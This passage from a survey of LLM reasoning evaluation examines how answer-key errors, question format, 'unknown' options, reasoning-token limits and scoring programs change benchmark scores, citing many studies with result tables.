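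*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) also reports few faults in three logic tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The researchers gave 600 questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. Nine were badly written and none had a wrong answer in the key. These counts are lower limits, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

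MALLS, a translation dataset that GPT-4 generated, is about as unreliable as FOLIO. Brunello and colleagues checked the first 100 questions of its test set, which its creators said people had checked, and found 42 wrong formulas and 51 ambiguous sentences. In one case, the sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula means that every relaxing vacation includes them. As a control, they included 213 logic exercises that students had solved and instructors had validated with an automatic tool, and reported no wrong formulas there.

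LogiQA and ReClor have no formulas, so a theorem prover can't check their answer keys directly. In LogiQA's human test, none of the three postgraduates chose the key's answer on about 5% of the 500 questions. Those questions may be very hard, or their keys may be wrong.

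## Does the form of the answer change the score?

Even with a correct answer key, a model can score differently on the same problem depending on whether it is posed as a true/false, multiple-choice or open question. One reason is that random guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the usual correction for chance:

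*s* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Random guessing scores 0 on this scale and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.2 with two answer options, 0.4 with three and 0.5 with five.

The formula assumes that a model either works out the answer or guesses at random among all the options, but real models often fall in between. A model that always rules out three of five options and picks at random between the other two scores 50%, or 37.5% after correction, although it never works out which answer is right. The formula also can't correct for a model's preference for one answer if the test's correct answers are unevenly distributed. A model that always answers "false" scores 100%, even after correction, on a test in which every statement is false.

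### The same problems in three formats

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same 300 deductive problems in different formats. The problems come from bAbI, an older collection of short question-and-answer tasks. Each answer depends on three facts, and the researchers added two irrelevant ones.

In the short-answer format, the model received only the facts and the question. The multiple-choice format had five options, the last being "Something else". In the true/false format, the model judged whether a proposed answer was right, once for the correct answer and once for a wrong one. The last column averages the two true/false scores.

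| Model | Short answer | Five options | "True" is correct | "False" is correct | True/false average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.33% | 79.00% | 67.67% | 97.00% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.67% | 59.00% | 77.33% | 88.00% | 82.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.67% | 30.00% | 16.33% | 92.67% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.67% | 20.67% | 36.33% | 19.33% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.33% | 39.33% | 99.33% | 19.00% | 59.2% |

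GPT-4o leads Llama 3 8B by 29 points on short answers, but the two are level on true/false questions. Gemma has the best score when "true" is correct and the worst when "false" is correct, because it accepted almost every answer the prompt proposed. GPT-3.5 rejected most of them.

GPT-4o also did better when "false" was correct, but an unbiased model would too. Song and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random from a list, so a model that works out a different wrong answer will still correctly reject the one in the prompt. If the list held ten wrong answers, an unbiased model with GPT-4o's short-answer accuracy would get about 98% of these questions right. The same model would get about 82% right when "true" is correct, but GPT-4o scored almost 15 points less.

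GPT-4o's true/false average is higher than its multiple-choice score before correction for chance, but lower afterwards (0.65 versus 0.74). Llama 3.2 1B scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably in part because some of its replies contained neither "true" nor "false".

The wording of the question affected the score as much as the format did. GPT-3.5 scored 16.33% when the prompt was worded as "Is the answer …?" and the proposed answer was correct, but 67.00% when the model had to judge a statement of the answer instead.

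Song and colleagues also ran the same test on 300 arithmetic problems, and GPT-4o scored between 89.45% and 97.67% in every format. The effect of format therefore depends on the task as well as the model. They asked each model each question only once, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Correct choices and correct reasoning

Trained students also read the models' replies and marked the reasoning as correct only if every step was right. When the correct answer was "false", GPT-4o chose it 97.00% of the time but reasoned correctly only 68.33% of the time. When the correct answer was "true", Gemma chose it 99.33% of the time but reasoned correctly only 30.67% of the time. Gemma often answered before giving any reasoning.

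Other replies worked out the right answer but then selected the wrong option, or none. This mismatch can't occur with short answers, because the model's own result is its final answer.

The option "Something else" was meant to make multiple choice more like a short-answer question, because a model can't assume that one of the other listed answers is right. It was the correct choice for a fifth of the problems in the table. When Song and colleagues made it the correct choice for all 300, GPT-3.5 scored 10.67% and Gemma scored zero. On the arithmetic problems, models often picked the listed number closest to their own result.

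GPT-4o scored 83.67% in this version, but its reasoning was correct in only 41.81% of cases. If it reached a wrong answer that wasn't on the list either, it could still be marked correct for choosing "Something else". Including this option can therefore lower a model's score despite good reasoning or raise it despite bad reasoning.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 28 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, DeepSeek V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. Replacing a wrong option instead made little difference. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate a result and check whether it is listed.

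Some of this drop may come from faulty questions. If the researchers remove the correct answer "a fetus", for example, "an embryo" may seem close enough to choose. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out such questions, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 72.4% of a sample. But training on questions of this type raised a small Llama model's score from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from a habit of choosing one of the other options rather than from a lack of knowledge.

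### Evidence from newer models

The closest tests of newer models use subjects other than logic. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared multiple choice with computed answers on identical problems. It counted a computed answer as correct if it was within 20% of the true value. Multiple-choice scores were still 12 to 27 points higher, even after correcting for chance and removing questions with faulty answer keys. When a model's computed answer was far off, the model often calculated the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then chose the nearest option, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

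*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models the same 150 news questions both with five answer options and without any. Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without. Correcting the first figure for chance lowers it to 83.6%, so lucky guesses explain only about three points of the gap. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, unlike in the deductive test.

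The options can also contain clues to the correct answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested models on the options without the question, and the reasoning model Qwen3 32B still scored 13 points above random guessing. Every reasoning model in that comparison did better than every non-reasoning model. A dataset with poorly chosen wrong options may therefore overstate the advantage of reasoning models.

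*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that current models, including reasoning models, can still have extreme preferences for "yes" or "no". It therefore reports accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and uses the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. By this measure, Gemma's true/false result in the table would be 19.00% instead of 59.2%, and Llama 3 8B would be ahead of GPT-4o by almost ten points.

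A preference for "no" can have two causes, which *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates with the question of whether 1 + 1 is 2. A model that answers "no" may have the arithmetic wrong, or it may favour the word "no" itself. Offering "yes" and "no" as lettered options helps to separate these causes.

### The "unknown" option

A model needs only one proof to justify answering "true", but to justify "unknown" it has to show that neither the statement nor its negation can be proved. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026) suggests that justifying "unknown" may be the hardest form of reasoning for this reason. However, a model that simply fails to find a proof will also answer "unknown", and it gets full marks if that is the label.

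This may be why models do so well on such questions in the benchmark from *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its generated problems are labelled "true", "false" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" is correct for 34.9% of the full test set.

| Model | Accuracy when "true" is correct | Accuracy when "false" is correct | Accuracy when "uncertain" is correct | Share of answers that were "uncertain" |
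|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 67.7% |

The weaker models answered "uncertain" far too often, but they did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on questions where "uncertain" was the correct answer. Their scores therefore depend heavily on how many of these questions a dataset contains. GPT-4o mini scored 51.8% overall, but only about 29% on questions labelled "true" or "false". Leaving out the "uncertain" questions increases GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4o mini from 37 points to 56.

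The way the benchmark is built also makes "uncertain" easier to spot. For questions with that answer, the program picks a statement that doesn't appear in the premises. Chen and colleagues found that a simple rule based on whether the statement's words occur in the text answered 85.3% of these questions correctly. This shortcut can't explain why models also answered "uncertain" when a proof existed.

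In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false", with and without "unknown" as a third choice. They used 500 questions from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, a generated dataset with proofs of up to 20 steps. The current version of the paper tests models from 2026.

The fourth column below, calculated from their results, shows the accuracy each model would reach if it tossed a coin on every question where it chose "unknown".

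| Dataset and model | Accuracy with "unknown" | Answered "unknown" | Expected accuracy with coin tosses | Accuracy without "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.0% | 42.4% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |
| FLD, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.1% | 38.6% | 73.4% | 76.5% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.4% | 19.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4 nano | 72.0% | 22.2% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
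| FOLIO, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 15.4% | 86.9% | 88.0% |

Dropping the "unknown" option raised accuracy by about 20 points on average, but random guessing would account for about 17 of them. Ling and colleagues argue that the models could answer these questions but chose "unknown" when the prompt allowed it. As evidence, they reran the questions that models had answered with "unknown", this time without that option, and about 66% of the answers were correct. Corrected for chance, that is 0.32, so the models may not have known the answer to roughly two-thirds of these questions, in which case "unknown" was a fair description of their position.

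Other results support Ling and colleagues more strongly. When they replaced "unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", models chose it almost as often. One reply included the explanation that the model would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The models also tended to give up on the same questions each time. Among smaller models, base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave up less often than tuned ones. This difference mostly disappeared in larger models.

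In this experiment, offering "true", "false" and "unknown" as options A, B and C changed accuracy by at most about four points. Adding "unknown" to ordinary four-option exam questions also had little effect. The largest drop on LogiQA was 4.2 points.

Models can answer "unknown" even more often when they can't write out their reasoning. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models the formulas from 204 FOLIO questions and asked for a label without any written reasoning. The correct label was "unknown" for about 34% of the questions. GPT-5.2 chose it for 57.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 75.5%, although the prompt discouraged it. Claude's accuracy was 42.2%, only eight points higher than if it had always answered "unknown". Some of the "unknown" answers marked wrong may have been right, however, because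 FOLIO's formulas contain errors.

A prompt can also make models avoid the label "unknown". *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) notes that models may favour the labels that appear in the solved examples. It also found preferences for both "true" and "unknown". An average score on a three-label test can hide whether models choose "unknown" too often or too rarely.

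### Listing every move of a puzzle

Some tests require much more than a label. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The model had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

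Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero as more disks were added, in most cases at around eight. The models also wrote less reasoning near that point, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have basic limits in exact computation.

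Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that long solutions exceed the output limit and that models sometimes stop on purpose to avoid a very long list. Several models did very well when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

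The table shows how long the lists are at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. It also gives the chance of an error-free list if every move has the same small, independent risk of error.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | No errors at 99% accuracy per move | No errors at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
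| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 0% | About 0% |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, a limit that makes 15 disks impossible but can't explain failure at eight. Lawsen first assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, but accepted in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit. In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used the same puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, no model ran out.

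The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation for the collapse, which is that small errors build up. A model that gets 99% of moves right will usually solve five disks and almost never nine, without any sudden change in its ability. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the collapse this way. Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this idea by setting DeepSeek R1's temperature to 0. The model still failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with random word choice. But a model can also make mistakes at temperature 0, so this result doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

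Shorter replies alone did not stop models from failing at the Tower of Hanoi. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a more elaborate system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by splitting the task among many model calls. Single models still struggle with long lists, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a collapse in tests that include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

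Lawsen's other objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had included these cases and counted every answer as a failure. They later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves.

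Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four people, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The 100-pair puzzle was easier even though its solution is longer, because a larger boat allows many more ways to cross.

Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles but wrong that output length accounts for the main result. However, Shojaee and colleagues measured whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without an error, which is a narrower ability than reasoning. A model could pass the program test without reasoning, because solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the model can write a solution from memory.

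### JSON and other fixed formats

Many evaluations ask for replies in a fixed format such as JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that this can lower scores on reasoning tasks, although it can raise them on classification tasks. Unreadable replies were not the main cause of the lower scores.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found losses that depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Change with JSON, in points | Change with XML, in points |
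|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −36.2 | −30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −28.0 | −28.0 |
| GPT-4o | −12.2 | −13.2 |

XML is also machine-readable but has a very different syntax. Because the losses were similar, the paper attributes them to the general burden of following a format. Letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

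The way a company's software enforces the format also matters. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored nine points lower in the built-in JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its accuracy fell to 10% with forced function calling, which requires the reply to consist of values for a program to use. The model typically filled in these values without reasoning first.

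These results come mainly from mathematics and from models that don't reason at length before they reply. In logic, Belardinelli and colleagues asked for JSON throughout ClosureBench, and the best models still scored close to 100%. Huang and colleagues required a fixed format that contained only the label. They warn that their FOLIO scores don't show the best that GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, and that the scores might change if the prompt left room for reasoning.

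## What do prompts, reasoning allowances and scoring programs change?

The wording of a prompt, the amount of reasoning a model may write and the program that marks its reply can all change a score, even if the questions and the answer format stay the same. Much of the research on these effects uses tests of mathematics, science or general knowledge, so the effects may differ in size on tests of logic.

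### Chain-of-thought and solved examples

For *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts in 110 of them. On average, chain-of-thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logical reasoning. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

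Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought produced moderate gains on ContextHub, a benchmark built from logical templates, but little or none on LSAT questions. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4, which gained eight points on RuleTaker and one point on LogiQA 2.0. So whether chain-of-thought helps with logic depends on the dataset. Sprague and colleagues found that it helps mainly with carrying out the steps of a solution, and less with planning them. This may explain the difference, because generated problems require many small, exact steps, while exam questions are often hard because the argument is difficult to understand.

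Solved examples also raised scores. GPT-4's average in the GLoRE study was 66.34% with no examples, 70.31% with one, 71.44% with two and 75.83% with five. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to "statistical adaptation rather than true reasoning", but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Examples also supply information that the question may leave out, such as the permitted labels or the rule that an unprovable statement counts as false. A model needs few examples to learn these conventions, and about 42% of GPT-4's gain came with the first one. If learning the conventions was the main cause of the gain, GPT-4 reasoned no better with examples, but its score without them understated how well it could reason.

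Prompting techniques matter much less for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought anyway. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets in subjects such as medicine, physics and mathematics, but not logic. On eight models that ran without a reasoning allowance, "Let me think step by step" raised average accuracy by 4.41 points. Four other prompts that ask for reasoning raised it by between 3.92 and 4.69 points, and the differences among the five were not significant. On four models with reasoning switched on, none of these prompts changed the average by more than 0.51 points. A technique in which the model first writes its own background document lowered accuracy by 2.95 points.

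An unfair comparison of the same data could easily reverse these results. On the eight non-reasoning models, which received every technique, the best reasoning prompt averaged 52.96% and direct prompting averaged 48.27%. But direct prompting averaged 60.79% over all the models that received it, because Preet and colleagues also used it, and no other technique, on 15 commercial reasoning models, which raised the average.

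### Effort settings and token limits

In the ReasonLab experiments, switching reasoning on had a larger effect than any prompt did, at least for some models. It added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added another 0.48 to 2.10 points, and the models used no more than a fifth of the larger allowance. Reasoning can't always be switched off. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions when the researchers requested no reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that prevents it.

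Long logic problems can use up far larger allowances. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) describe a line of up to 1,024 people in shuffled statements such as "Joseph is in front of James", then ask whether one person is in front of another. GPT-5.4 did better on these problems at higher effort settings. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 100% of the problems it finished but scored 87.0% overall, because unfinished answers counted as wrong.

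A paper could report either figure as the model's accuracy. The 100% is probably too high, since a model is more likely to finish the easier problems, and the 87.0% is probably too low, since Qwen might have solved some of the problems it didn't finish if it had had more tokens. Jiang and Zhai recommend reporting both the accuracy on finished answers and the share of answers that the model finished.

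A token limit can also change the ranking of models. Suppose model A solves 90% of a set of questions and needs 20,000 tokens for each, while model B solves 80% and needs 3,000. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, A scores zero and B still scores 80%. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measured this effect by rescoring complete replies from six models as if the models had stopped at limits from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The replies stayed the same, so only the limit could change the scores. Accuracy dropped at very different rates, and the models that wrote less tended to lose less, whether or not they were the most accurate without a limit.

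Models can score lower when their reasoning is cut short than when they don't reason at all. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that Gemini solved 67% of a set of mathematics competition problems without reasoning but 17% with a shortened chain of thought. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that its model scored 68.9% on questions about images without reasoning, 61.6% with an allowance of 1,024 tokens, 72.3% with 4,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. Evaluations of this model could therefore disagree about whether reasoning helps, depending on the allowance they used.

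*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and has which pet. Surprisingly, versions trained to follow instructions beat versions trained to think at length. The thinking versions may have reached the token limit on large puzzles, but differences in training could also explain the result.

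Raising the limit doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised a small model's limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and most replies that had exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that in a question-and-answer game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort sometimes used up to 61,000 tokens on reasoning and ran out of space before finishing its answer. At medium effort, it beat two other models running at high effort. The highest setting doesn't always produce a model's best score. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that maximum effort lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a science test and of GPT-5.2 on a programming test.

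Some researchers state the reasoning allowance in the prompt but don't enforce it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a request for 256 tokens of reasoning produced 433 on average, and larger requests had no detectable effect on accuracy. So asking a model to reason briefly is a different test from cutting it off.

The company that hosts an open model can set its own token limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Several hosting companies allowed fewer, and others cut replies off below their advertised limit. At Amazon Bedrock, the effort setting did not reach the model correctly, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance.

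Researchers can check whether the length limit affected their results by reporting how many replies it cut off. *GTA* (2026), which tests models on problems about networks, reports that 1.2% of replies were cut off and another 0.8% of answers were unreadable. Two versions of its system differ by 7.0 points on easy problems and 3.8 on hard ones, so these failures can't explain the whole difference.

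### Models that only continue text

Some studies of reasoning use base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that such studies can't show the limits of language models in general. A base model writes a likely continuation, which may be a wrong answer. A textbook, for example, might give C as the answer and then explain why C is a common mistake. If a model imitates that textbook, a program that reads only the letter will record a failure of reasoning, even though the model did what it was trained to do.

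To illustrate the argument, they gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of this form:

> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,

"Sam made dinner" follows from the two sentences "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch". In another 7,600 prompts, the second sentence was "Sam made dinner". "Ann had lunch" doesn't follow in this case, because Sam may have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch. Most of the models usually wrote the valid conclusion in the first case and the invalid one in the second.

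Chan and colleagues explain both results with one copying rule. The model picks the name that has appeared only once, then repeats the words that came after it. This rule happens to give a valid conclusion for the first prompt and a fallacy for the second, so on this view the model isn't reasoning in either case.

The results fit the copying rule but don't establish that the models follow it, because the experiment recorded only their output. The experiment also included no instruction-trained models, so it doesn't show whether instruction training removes the fallacy. The smallest Gemma 3 model mostly avoided the predicted fallacy. Chan and colleagues count this in favour of their view too, because such models made other mistakes, like changing the tense or mixing up lunch and dinner. If both results support the theory, the experiment is a weak test of it. The general argument is stronger,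 since it depends only on what base models learn to do.

Chan and colleagues also address the objection that base models' training data often include instructions with correct answers, which blurs the boundary with instruction-trained models. They reply that these data also contain wrong answers, whereas developers select instruction-training data to exclude them. Another objection is that researchers can steer a base model to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues accept this if the researchers check that the steering works. They also accept that a base model's score can help predict its score after further training. But when the score rises after training, it remains unclear how much of the rise comes from better reasoning and how much from a greater tendency to follow instructions.

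The argument affects Ling and colleagues' finding that small base models choose "unknown" less often than instruction-trained ones, because the base models may not have been answering the question. It doesn't affect the results for GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and other chat or reasoning models, which have all had training of this kind.

### Three ways to score an answer

The earlier multiple-choice question about Ada and Ben has the options (A) Ben drinks tea, (B) Ben is an early riser, (C) Ada drinks tea and (D) Ada is a baker. A model might reply, "A gardener is an early riser, and every early riser drinks tea, so Ada must drink tea."

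A program that scores by option probability ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up how likely the model is to write each letter next, instead of reading the model's reply. If the probabilities are 10% for A, 5% for B, 20% for C and 25% for D, the program records D. It ignores the remaining 40%, which belongs to other words, such as the first word of an explanation. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) describes two variants. One compares the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. The other does the same but shows the model one option at a time.

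Pattern matching works on the written reply. A strict pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, finds nothing here, so the program marks the reply wrong. A looser pattern that accepts the first standalone A, B, C or D matches the "A" in "A gardener", so the program records option A.

The third method uses a second language model. An extractor model receives the question, the options and the reply, and identifies the option that the reply supports. A judge model also receives the correct answer and checks whether the reply agrees with it.

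| Method | What it uses | Recorded answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Probability of each letter after "Answer:" | D | Wrong |
| Strict pattern | "Answer:" followed by a letter | None | Wrong |
| Loose pattern | First separate A, B, C or D | A | Wrong |
| Extractor or judge model | Meaning of the whole reply | C | Correct |

Scoring by option probability is fast and always yields an answer, but it doesn't let the model write out its reasoning first. The other methods let it reason in writing but can misread its answer.

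### Scoring programs and human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with human judgement. Four people read 1,000 replies from eight small models to MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, and noted which option each reply chose, if any. The table shows how well each method agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

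| Method | Question only | Chain-of-thought | Required answer format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Extractor model (xFinder-Llama) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All three methods worked well when the prompt or the examples fixed the form of the answer. They did worse when the model could write freely, and chain-of-thought replies were the hardest to read.

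The choice of scoring program can hide the benefit of chain-of-thought. When the researchers used pattern matching to find the answers, the eight models averaged 57.6% on the full set of questions with chain-of-thought and 57.7% with a required format. With an extractor model, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, a gain of 2.3 points from chain-of-thought. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought replies. Some of those replies may not have contained one, because the models had to stop after 512 tokens.

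Extractor models also make the opposite mistake, accepting an answer from a reply that has no valid one. The human readers counted self-contradictory replies as having no valid answer, such as one that explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues had another model write 1,000 self-contradictory replies, and xFinder-Llama recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid.

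The extractor also sometimes solved the question itself. In one test on school science questions, none of the replies chose an option, but xFinder-Llama still named one for 67.6% of them, and 82.3% of those choices were correct. In an evaluation, it would have credited the tested model with answers the model never gave. The researchers wrote these replies to provoke the error, so the error is probably much rarer in ordinary use.

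The largest effects of scoring programs come from cybersecurity evaluations. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight benchmarks, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives some of the most extreme cases.

| Model | Original or first procedure | Score | Changed procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged | Whole reply must match the key | 0.3% | Beginning of the reply must match | 80.0% |
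| Gemma 4 | Pattern matching on a written answer | 45.7% | Option probability | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | Pattern matching on a written answer | 85.9% | Option probability | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 | Unreadable replies left out | 100.0% | Unreadable replies count as wrong | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Limit of 5 tokens | 0.3% | Limit of 16 tokens | 81.4% |

Gemma 4 scored 100% because only two of its 1,000 replies were readable, and both were correct. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the company that hosts the model rejects any limit below 16 tokens. Its score of 0.3% came from a few letters in the error messages that the scoring program counted as correct answers.

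Typical effects were much smaller. Among the models affected, the median difference was 1.3 points between extraction rules and 2.8 points between option probability and written answers. A gap of 80 points usually means the scoring program has failed, which a researcher would notice by reading a few raw replies. Differences of two or three points are harder to spot but can still reverse the order of two similar models. The two rows for option probability also show that neither method always gives higher scores, since option probability raised Gemma 4's score by 41 points and lowered Qwen3.6's by 27.

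Two papers that use the same judge model may mark the same replies differently if they run it at different effort settings. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B agreed with the reference marks on 72% of proofs at minimal effort and 84% at the highest effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84% at both its default and its high setting.

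### Marks for doubt and second attempts

A researcher can also change what earns a mark. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies six schemes from school and university testing to 31 models, using science and general-knowledge questions. Under negative marking, a model may skip a question for 0 points. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer among *n* options costs 1/(*n* − 1). With four options, a random guess earns

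1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

on average. For a model that never skips a question, the average mark is the same as accuracy corrected for chance.

Another scheme requires a confidence level with each answer. A low-confidence answer scores 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong, a medium-confidence answer scores 2 or −2, and a high-confidence answer scores 3 or −6. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected scores are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6. Medium confidence therefore has a higher expected score than low only if *p* is above two thirds, and high confidence has the highest only if *p* is above 80%. A model that is often wrong but always reports high confidence can score below zero overall.

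These two schemes ranked the models in nearly the same order as ordinary accuracy. Other schemes, including one that rewards models for ruling out wrong options and one that lets them try again until they are right, changed the order more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. These schemes reward additional abilities, such as correcting a mistake after feedback, so their rankings don't show that the ordinary one is wrong. A logic test with the label "unknown" would need a different word for skipping a question, because "unknown" is a claim about what the premises prove.

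### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Alzahrani and colleagues ranked 11 models on MMLU and found that small changes moved some models by up to eight places. The researchers replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, moved the correct option to a fixed position, or changed how the program calculated the probability of each option. With 14,042 questions, the margin of error for each score is less than one point, so random variation in the choice of questions can't explain such large shifts. Other small changes hardly affected the ranking.

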